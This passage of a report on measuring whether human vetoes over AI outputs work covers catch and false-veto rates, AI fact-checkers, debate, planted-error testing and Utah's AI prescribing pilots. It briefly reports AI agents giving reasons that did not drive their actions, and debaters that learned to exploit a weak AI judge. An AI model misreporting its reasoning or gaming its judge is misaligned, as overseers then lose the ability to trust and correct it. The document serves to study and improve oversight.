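McLaughlin and Spiess also derive a rule for when to withhold a recommendation. The designer first finds how often each kind of unaided decision was a mistake. If a wrong hire and a wrong refusal are equally serious, the algorithm should recommend the opposite decision only where more than half of those decisions were mistakes. In the game, unaided participants turned down about a third of applicants with one personality type, all of whom were good, so under the rule the algorithm recommends hiring that type. Of the applicants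 they hired with another type, 43% were bad. The purely predictive algorithm recommended refusing this type, but under the rule the algorithm makes no recommendation because most of the hires were right.

The rule is safe only if people are at least as likely to follow the advice when they would have been wrong without it as when they would have been right. It also requires knowing how rejected applicants would have performed, which the game's designers knew but real employers do not.

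An AI agent could withhold a recommendation by asking a question instead of proposing an action. If it asks whether anyone still needs the old files, the developer might think of the audit before seeing a command to approve. The hiring game did not test this, and too many questions would tire people just as approval requests do. The agent would have to limit its questions to subjects on which its users have often known something it did not.

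## Giving the overseer evidence that separates errors from good outputs

The value of a veto depends on what the overseer can see. A developer deciding whether to let an agent delete files might read the agent's assurance that they are obsolete, or a log showing that a colleague opened them yesterday. The assurance does little to separate a good deletion from a bad one, because the agent would probably give it even if it were mistaken. The log is more useful because it usually looks different when somebody still needs the files.

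An aid improves discrimination if it raises the catch rate without raising the false-veto rate, or lowers the false-veto rate without lowering the catch rate. If both rates move in the same direction, the aid may only have changed how readily people veto. That can be useful when overseers veto far too often or too rarely, but a simple instruction might work just as well. A notice that AI makes mistakes, for example, is the same for every output, so it cannot help the overseer tell which ones to reject.

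### Verdicts, explanations and raw evidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be better than they are at the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict, so the researchers could show raters some of these parts and hide others. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using a different group of about 72 people for each.

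The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and gave the right verdict only 60.5% of the time. Each rating counted as either "accurate" or "inaccurate", so disagreeing with a wrong verdict was in effect catching an error, and disagreeing with a right verdict was a false veto. The table converts the results on that basis. The catch rate in the last row is an estimate from the overall scores, and d′ comes from the bell-curve model.

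| What raters saw | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61.5% | 28.7% | 67.3% | 0.9 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 64.0% | 20.7% | 73.3% | 1.2 |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | about 45% | 14% | 69.8% | 1.0 |

The quotations reduced false vetoes by eight percentage points without lowering the catch rate. Adding the reasoning and the verdict made raters agree with the fact-checker much more often, whether it was right or wrong. Raters were only slightly better at telling errors from good outputs than with no help, so most of that change was in how readily they disagreed.

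Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance whenever raters saw a verdict together with either the reasoning or a confidence score. Repeated warnings that the information could be misleading did not prevent it, and neither did a bonus for accuracy, which the researchers tried with the version that included reasoning and a verdict. A possible reason for the over-reliance is that the fact-checker often found sound quotations but drew the wrong conclusion from them, while a rater who saw only the quotations could still draw the right one.

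The raters who saw only quotations did not know the verdict, so they were not vetoing an output in the usual sense. The fact-checker was also much weaker than current models. A better model's reasoning would be right more often, but it might also be more convincing when wrong.

Other evidence also gives little support to the idea that explanations help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice. In four of the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, some participants saw the AI's explanation as well as its answer. Across 16 such conditions, explanations did not consistently improve people's ability to tell the two apart. Dermatologists who received explanations were no more accurate than those who received only the advice.

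*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports an experiment in which 290 people solved puzzles by judging whether a set of words contained a particular theme. Those who received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in their ability to tell whether the theme was present. People who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation needed about as much evidence to say yes as people without AI, but they took 49 seconds per puzzle, versus 29 for those who saw only a recommendation. The experiment measured how well people solved the puzzles, so it is only indirect evidence about catching AI errors.

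Explanations can also make an overseer too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, five language models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. They caught at least 99% of the errors, regardless of how much detail the assistant gave about its own checking. But in the most affected model, the false-veto rate rose from 58% when the assistant gave no such detail to 96% when it gave the most. When the reviews weren't labeled by restaurant, the models justified about 60% of their false vetoes by saying they couldn't connect the evidence to a restaurant. Adding the labels greatly reduced false vetoes. Human overseers may react differently, but they also need to know which claim each piece of evidence supports.

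An AI agent's account of its own work may also be wrong. According to Mitchell and colleagues, agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions, so an overseer should rely on a separate log where one exists.

### Combining human and AI ratings by confidence

Jain and colleagues also used the fact-checker's confidence to decide when to rely on people. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining answers that matched that verdict. When confidence was above 62%, they accepted the verdict. Otherwise they used the majority view of several human raters.

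This is a form of routing, and it worked because the fact-checker's accuracy fell more than people's on the sentences it was unsure about. On all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time and the human majority 80.6%. Combining them gave 89.3%, or 91.3% when the raters had the search results and quotations. Errors fell from about 236 with the fact-checker alone to 205 and 167, respectively. However, about 125 of the remaining errors were on sentences where the fact-checker was confident, so raters had no chance to correct them.

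Part of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may be due to practice, because some raters had taken part before. In a later round, practised raters without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. By then, showing raters the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output with its verdict and confidence score made them less accurate than giving them no help. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it.

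An organisation that adopts such an aid would therefore need to check periodically that it still helps. A new employee may need the AI to find the relevant passage in a contract, while an experienced lawyer may find it without help and be more at risk of following the AI when it misreads the passage.

### Critics and debates

A critique model is an AI that looks for faults in another AI's output. Jain and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that in 2024 OpenAI's CriticGPT was better at this than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. The CriticGPT research also found a trade-off between finding more faults and avoiding false ones. An overseer who vetoes whenever the critic objects will catch only the errors the critic catches, and will veto every good output it wrongly faults.

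A critique is more useful if the overseer can check it. "This code may be unsafe" gives a developer little information to check, but "the program crashes if the customer's name is blank" is a claim the developer can test in a minute. If the program runs normally, the developer can dismiss the objection and keep the code.

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, partly in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments up to 2024, which had mixed results. Short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Debates helped when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, but not consistently when everyone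 had the same information.

Carro and colleagues tested the method with 507 judgments by non-experts in the subjects under debate. Each question offered a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, such as supersonic airliners. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements, in three rounds of up to 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was false in half of the sessions, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

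This is better evidence for debate than most of the earlier experiments, but the benefit was modest. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started lower. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. High-confidence judgments were also more reliable. Among participants who had read a debate, 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right, though this group made up only 28% of the total.

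Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but reduced that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. A single persuasive adviser could also mislead a well-informed judge. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been given a true background belief, fell from 92% to 75% accuracy after it questioned an adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested claims about Covid and the climate, confidently wrong advisers also sharply reduced the accuracy of AI judges, while debates reduced it less.

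Some features of a debate affect the result but aren't evidence of which side is right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that the second speaker has an advantage when debaters take turns, which Carro and colleagues avoided by having both sides write at once. The same research found that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, which helps the judge when the model's belief is correct but favors the wrong side when the model is confidently mistaken. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

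None of these debate experiments measured vetoes of an agent's actions. A debate produces a case against every output, including good ones, which could raise the false-veto rate. But a debater's question could also remind the overseer of private information.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is meant to prevent anchoring by changing the order of work. In a 2021 study, *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by requiring an initial decision before the AI's advice appears. Jain and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such measures can reduce over-reliance. But committing to an answer may also make people reject more correct advice, and judging first did not protect participants in the heart-sound experiment from a failing AI.

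In a larger trial with a more capable AI, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026, *From tool to teammate*) compared the two orders by randomly assigning sessions with 70 US physicians to one or the other. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, giving possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. In one order, they saw the answer of a customised GPT-4 system first. In the other, they answered using ordinary references and then saw the AI's answer. The system could also compare the physician's answers with its own, marking agreements and disagreements and criticising each diagnosis.

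Physicians using only ordinary references scored 75% on average. Those who then received the AI's opinion scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. The difference between the two workflows could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score.

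Judging first therefore brought no measurable benefit in this trial and may have made the most important decisions worse. But the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's answers, so the trial cannot show how often physicians catch such errors, which is the rate judging first is supposed to protect. After physicians who answered first saw the AI's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Keeping every initial answer would have avoided the losses but missed many more gains.

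The trial also found that the AI anchored on the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it answered first. This happened despite instructions to disregard the physician's answer. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore get the AI's answer before giving it the physician's.

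Berger and colleagues recommend keeping the judgments fully separate. A person and an AI answer the same question independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. In all 10 datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, but it required a second person in 22–49% of cases.

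The procedure's advantage seems to come from a better threshold. The table uses the same rough method as the earlier estimate from these data. It covers 1,000 cases, of which the AI gets 230 wrong.

| Procedure | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Catch rate | False-veto rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises one person | 104 | 139 | 45% | 18% | 0.8 |
| Second person settles disagreements | 61 | 61 | 27% | 8% | 0.8 |

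The second procedure rejects fewer answers than ordinary advice does, both correct and wrong, and separates the two about equally well. This raises accuracy to about that of the AI alone, which is a real gain over ordinary advice. But ordinary advice stops 43 more errors, though it also causes 78 more false vetoes, so it would be the better choice wherever a missed error does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a false veto. These figures are averages over very different tasks, and the balance could easily differ in any one of them.

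### A warning signal for each case

An organisation can also direct the overseer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who had earlier measured the effect of flawed ChatGPT recommendations, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

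Half of the trial tested a nudge, a change in how information appears that leaves people free to choose. Physicians in the nudged group saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and each recommendation came with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. The control group saw the recommendations alone. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the nudged group 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

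The two parts of the nudge probably work differently. ChatGPT's test accuracy is the same in every case, so it can change how ready a physician is to disagree in general but cannot show which recommendations are flawed. The traffic light can help identify them because it varies from case to case. The same physicians received both parts, so the trial does not show how much each contributed.

The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six cases. If the nudge had no effect on the three cases with sound recommendations, it raised scores on the three flawed ones by about 15 points. But it may also have helped physicians accept good advice, or made them reject some good advice while improving their scores on the flawed cases. We would need separate scores for flawed and sound recommendations to know whether physicians got better at telling them apart.

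The deliberate errors may have been easier for the three models to detect than errors ChatGPT makes by itself. Models trained on similar data can share a misconception, and then the light would be green for a wrong answer. Like a router, the light would also miss a genuine exception that depends on a fact absent from the written case, and a physician who had learned to trust the light might be less likely to ask the patient.

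### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a computer can supply almost perfect evidence that an argument is valid. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of the program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules, so a reader who cannot follow the argument can rely on the check. If the kernel rejects a sound proof because a step is missing, the author can add the step and try again, so a false veto usually causes only a delay.

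Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the largest example so far. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to produce a complete proof in Lean, about 43.1 million lines long.

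The work exposed many small mistakes in the published proof, along with 34 departures from it that were more noteworthy and needed resolving. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report finding a problem in a published argument and proving the theorem another way. Expert readers can miss a gap like this for decades, but Lean's kernel does not accept a proof that contains one.

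People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a simple example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written a false statement, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, though it would not accept any proof of it.

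A true statement that is weaker than its author intended is harder to notice, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 papers whose code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did. One of these papers proves a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is an intermediate result. An overseer who knew only that the paper came with checked code might think the check covered the whole result.

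To confirm the statement of the classification, a person has to examine about 5,600 lines of definitions. This is demanding but possible for a specialist, whereas nobody could carefully read 43.1 million lines. In November 2026 the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The author considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false, so no proof would pass. Human readers can look specifically for definitions that are too broad, which could escape this test because a list that admits too much is easier to prove complete.

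Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author declined to say anything about the proof until the code had run successfully on that machine.

### Fields without a complete checker

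Few other fields have anything comparable. Software comes closest, since a computer can prove that a program meets a formal specification. But most programs have no complete specification, and tests cover only the situations their authors thought of. A specification can also omit what the user cares about, as a Lean statement can.

No program can certify a whole decision as correct in medicine, law, hiring, business strategy or public policy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, only the final diagnosis had a predefined correct answer, and expert graders used their own judgment for everything else. Sales forecasts and diagnoses can be compared with later events, but too late for an overseer who has to decide now. Jain and colleagues suggest that there may already be no good way to get reliable answers to moral questions against which to measure a rater.

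A computer can still check parts of an output in these fields. The DeepMind fact-checker's software confirmed that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so raters could concentrate on whether the source was relevant and trustworthy. For a plan to open a second shop, a program could check the arithmetic and compare the sales figures with the company's accounts, but the manager would still have to judge whether enough customers would come.

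## Testing whether a veto still works

An organisation that gives someone a veto usually records how many outputs that person approves and rejects. These counts are weak evidence of whether the veto works, because a careful overseer and a careless one can have the same record. Suppose two overseers each review 1,000 outputs and veto 5. The first overseer's AI made 5 errors, and she vetoed 4 of them along with 1 good output. The second overseer's AI made 50 errors, and he vetoed 5 outputs without reading any, so he probably caught none.

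Requiring a minimum number of vetoes would not help. If 1% of outputs are wrong and managers require overseers to veto 5%, at least four in five vetoes will block correct outputs.

The organisation needs to know the catch rate and the false-veto rate. The catch rate is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the errors the overseer missed. One solution is to plant known errors among the outputs.

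### Planted errors in airport screening

Many airports already do this. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a passenger's belongings and records whether the screener finds it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that the planted images expose screeners to threats more often, give them feedback they would otherwise lack, and let airports measure each screener's hit rate, the share of planted items the screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below the minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

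Screeners at one European airport found 88% of the planted items, and earlier studies reported 80–90%. Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their coding sessions. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but searching for threats is a screener's main job, and whether screeners are allowed to keep doing it can depend on their scores.

Airports use each stored image many times, about 376 times a year on average at this airport, so they can also learn which items screeners tend to miss. A company could reuse types of planted error in the same way to learn which ones its overseers tend to miss. But the hit rate means little without a count of false alarms.

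Riz à Porta and colleagues also asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images looked. They judged that 34% contained a visual flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with bags.

Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall, so the flaws cannot explain most of the high score. The study did not test whether planted images help screeners find real weapons.

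### How many errors a test needs

Let n be the number of wrong outputs that an overseer reviews. The usual 95% margin of error for the catch rate h is

m = 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n).

If h is near 50%, estimating it with a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 wrong outputs. At an error rate of 0.1%, an overseer would meet that many in about 96,000 outputs. Someone who reviews 200 a day would need 480 working days, and another person would have to find all the errors to check the result. If the organisation plants one error in every 100 outputs, the same test takes 48 working days. A margin of five points would need four times as many errors.

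Anthropic planted one command for each of 1,053 testers. That is enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within about two percentage points, but not to tell whether any particular tester is a good overseer.

Good outputs are plentiful, but when errors are rare, testers need to estimate the false-veto rate very precisely. If 0.1% of outputs are errors, the veto catches half of them, and a false veto does as much harm as a missed error, the veto breaks even at one false veto per 2,000 good outputs. Estimating so small a rate takes tens of thousands of good outputs. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a false veto, the break-even rate is about 5%, and a few hundred good outputs are enough for a useful estimate.

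### Problems with planted errors

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the AI's own. People tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, so an overseer who catches most of them may still miss genuine exceptions, which often depend on a fact that only the overseer knows. Testers can imitate these exceptions more closely by hiding a fact from the AI and letting it make its own mistake. For example, a hospital could remove a patient's allergy from the AI's copy of an old record, leave it in the physician's copy, and see whether the physician rejects the resulting prescription. The faulty risk scores in Allegheny County created a similar test by accident.

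A planted error must also be harmless if the overseer approves it. This was easy for Anthropic because it altered only the displayed text, but a hospital that tested physicians during real work would need a reliable way to cancel a flawed prescription before it reached a pharmacy.

Planting errors makes the AI seem worse than it is, which can change the overseer's threshold for a veto. Suppose an overseer's catch rate rises from 30% to 50% and the false-veto rate from 0.5% to 2%. In the bell-curve model, both pairs of rates give a d′ of about 2.05, so the overseer is no better at telling wrong outputs from good ones. If 10 of 10,000 real outputs are wrong, the overseer now stops 2 more errors and blocks about 150 more good outputs. This is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 75 times as much harm as a false veto. An airport can easily justify that trade, but a company checking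 routine emails probably cannot. The catch rate may also fall again once the planting stops.

Overseers may learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners identified some planted images because they looked artificial, and they warn that screeners might start looking for visual flaws instead of weapons. Overseers may also resent the tests, particularly if managers use the results mainly to punish them. Telling overseers that they are being tested and what they missed may reduce the resentment.

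### Scoring real vetoes

To check whether an overseer's everyday vetoes are right, which planted errors cannot show, the organisation can have overseers log a reason for each veto, then ask a second person to judge a mixture of vetoed and approved outputs without knowing which is which. A reviewer who knew an output had been vetoed might look for a fault or hesitate to contradict a colleague.

Blind review can mark a correct veto as false because the second person may lack the overseer's private information. For example, a reviewer who had not heard about the audit would approve the deletion of the old files. The reviewer should first judge the output blind, then read the logged reason and check whether the fact it cites is true and would have mattered.

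Suppose an overseer vetoes 200 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers examine all 200 and find that 60 vetoes were correct. They also examine 500 randomly chosen outputs from the 9,800 approved and find 2 errors. If the rest are similar, the overseer missed about 39 errors, so the catch rate is about 61% and the false-veto rate about 1.4%. But because the sample contained only 2 errors, the true number of missed errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 141, which puts the catch rate between 30% and 93%. Because this estimate uses real errors, it is a useful check on estimates from planted ones, but it needs a much larger sample to be precise.

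Simulation can sometimes show whether a veto was right, though not for decisions such as bail. A company can run a rejected command in an isolated copy of its systems and see whether it does damage. If the command deletes files, however, the test won't show whether a colleague needs them.

The results can then go back to the overseers. A developer who learns that nearly all her vetoes of unfamiliar command options were false can stop making them. The feedback should also include errors she missed, because repeated reports that nothing was wrong may make her less willing to object.

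### Finding people whose vetoes are informative

Scoring vetoes can also show which overseers to rely on, although estimates for individuals will often be as imprecise as they were for the bail judges. If 13 of an overseer's 20 vetoes were correct, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 85%. If 60 overseers each made 20 vetoes, each with a 50% chance of being correct, three or four would still be right at least 14 times.

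An organisation should check whether an overseer's promising record holds up on new cases before acting on it, and compare only overseers who review similar outputs. It could then send difficult cases to those with the best records and require the others to get a colleague's agreement before a veto takes effect. This would reduce false vetoes, but if it makes objecting embarrassing or slow, overseers may approve outputs they believe are wrong.

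### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing oversight that loosens in stages. In October 2026, the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan for the stages.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
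|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

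Physicians have a veto only in the first stage. After that, they can find mistakes and prevent later ones, but the patient may already have used the treatment. The company chose acne partly because it considers acne treatment low-risk, which makes later review more reasonable than it would be for a drug such as a blood thinner.

Meeting the targets is weaker evidence than it may seem. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. If none of 500 does, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

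A more basic problem is that physicians who approve every prescription unread would agree with the AI 100% of the time, which would help it pass. Using two independent physicians makes this less likely, but both could still be too trusting. Adding 30 flawed prescriptions to the first stage would be a rough check on this. If the physicians rejected 27 of them, their agreement with the AI on the real cases would be much stronger evidence in its favor.

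In an earlier pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of common prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the fact, and later they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company must report how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and refusals, but its plan sets no minimum agreement rate for reducing review.

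In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This is reassuring only to the extent that those physicians would catch wrong renewals.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second physician would have approved about 6 of every 9 renewals the first held back.

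By the second physician's standard, about two thirds of the vetoes were false. But the vetoes were probably not random, because the second physician shared about a third of the first's objections. If those objections had nothing to do with the case, the share should have been only about 9%, the usual rate of objection. Part of the difference could be because the second physician knew about the objection. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

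These figures still don't give a catch rate, because any missed errors would be among the 91 recommendations the first physicians approved. If a second review of those found 2 wrong renewals, the first physicians would have caught 3 of 5 errors, but if it found 12, they would have caught only 3 of 15.

Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* also report that physicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging for the AI but complicates a fixed target such as 95%. If careful physicians often disagree with each other, even an excellent AI might miss the target, and less careful reviewers would make it easier to meet.

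The state has also looked at how serious the disagreements were. Doctronic rated none of the early ones above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page on the pilot's progress. Such ratings help estimate B, the harm that a correct veto prevents. An outside team also tested the AI by trying to misuse it, and found possible weaknesses. Planted errors would test the physicians instead.

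### When to loosen or tighten review

A low number of vetoes justifies less review only if the overseer would have noticed errors. Suppose second reviewers confirm that 4 vetoes per 1,000 outputs were correct. If the overseer catches 80% of planted errors, the AI probably made about 5 errors, and 1 got through. If the overseer catches 20%, the AI probably made about 20, and 16 got through. This calculation assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find.

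| Vetoes | Planted errors | Likely explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Mostly caught | The AI makes few errors | Review fewer outputs |
| Few | Mostly missed | The overseer is not checking, or cannot recognise errors | Improve the overseer's evidence or use another check before loosening |
| Many, mostly correct | Mostly caught | The AI makes many errors | Keep full review and fix the AI |
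| Many, mostly false | Caught or missed | The overseer is too suspicious or discriminates poorly | Ask for specific, checkable reasons |

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. A few hundred cases without a failure may be enough for acne cream, but not for an AI agent that can delete a hospital's records.

A periodic sample can be slow to reveal that an AI has become worse. If an AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong, a 10% sample will miss every error in more than a third of months. Reports from people who see the consequences may be quicker. Doctronic's plan includes counting how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician's review, and a pharmacist may know about a medicine that the patient forgot to mention. Software can also track how often overseers disagree with the AI, a clue that most participants in the heart-sound experiment missed.

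A serious incident, a fall in the catch rate or an unexplained rise in disagreements should be enough to tighten review while someone investigates. A new version of the AI should also return to an earlier stage, at least briefly, because the previous version's record may not apply to it. The tightening can be limited to part of the AI's work. During the Doctronic pilot, one drug came off the list of medicines the AI could renew, while the rest of the pilot continued.

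Loosening review can also make it harder to tighten again, because physicians who rarely review prescriptions get little practice. An organisation can keep giving them a few real and planted cases to judge, even after most outputs take effect without review.

### Frameworks for measuring oversight

Several recent frameworks treat oversight quality as something to measure. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims: handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails; error detection, in which the person finds and corrects bad outputs; and synergy, in which the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. These aims need different tests. A handover test might measure how well a physician manages after the system shuts down, while the catch rate and false-veto rate measure error detection. To show synergy, the combined result must also beat the AI alone.

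Gaube and colleagues also separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many cases and change the AI. Utah's first stage is real-time oversight, and its later stages are closer to systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording who monitors what and who can intervene. They illustrate it with examples from several fields but do not test whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

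Mitchell and colleagues criticise developers of AI agents for judging success by speed, accuracy and the amount of work completed, while treating oversight as a separate matter. Their recommendations include rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue. Related research supports parts of this advice, but Mitchell and colleagues do not test the whole programme.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the ability to override an AI does not show in its output, so regulators can observe only procedures, such as whether a company has assigned and trained an overseer. Planted errors partly answer this objection because they require people to demonstrate the ability. Bauer instead uses a formal model, without field data, to analyse contracts in which a provider promises to pay if its work fails.

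The signal detection account of oversight has more supporting evidence, but Berger and colleagues analysed judgments from existing experiments on AI advice, not from people who hold a veto at work. Threat image projection has been used much more in real jobs, but those screeners look for a known set of dangerous objects, and an AI agent's overseer has no such list.

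## Reasons to keep a veto that does not raise accuracy

An organisation may have reasons to keep an overseer's veto even if tests show that it does not improve results. A veto can make someone answerable for a decision, give people affected by the decision a way to object, leave choices about aims to humans, or stop a rare disaster. Some of these reasons support a different power than a veto over every output.

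### Someone to answer for the decision

A patient harmed by a wrong prescription will want to know who is responsible. An AI cannot lose a medical licence or pay damages, so a person or an institution has to answer for the harm. The physician who approved the prescription is an obvious candidate, and knowing this may make her more careful.

However, a physician with the power to reject prescriptions cannot necessarily tell which ones are wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no real means of preventing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator closest to an accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

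Accountability also does not require a veto over each output. The hospital's managers chose the AI, decided how to test it, and set how many prescriptions each physician must review per hour. These choices probably affect the number of errors more than any one physician does, so the managers can reasonably be held accountable. Blaming the physician is fair only if a careful colleague with the same evidence and time would have caught the mistake. The hospital could check this by planting similar errors.

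### A way for affected people to object

Someone who is refused a loan may know that the unpaid debt on her record belongs to another person with the same name. If she can tell a loan officer who has the power to reverse the refusal, the officer gains information that the AI lacked. The applicant has in effect reported the exception herself. Even if the refusal stands, she has had a hearing, which many people value for its own sake. Green cites research in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

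This is a good argument for appeals, but a weaker one for reviewing every decision in advance. An appeal brings in new facts, while an officer who routinely approves the AI's decisions usually sees only the file. Appeals still miss some mistakes, because people rarely contest mistakes in their favour and cannot contest a decision they never hear about. An appeal also comes too late when the harm is immediate and permanent.

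An appeal is useful only if the person who hears it can change the result. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a case where that power was missing. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

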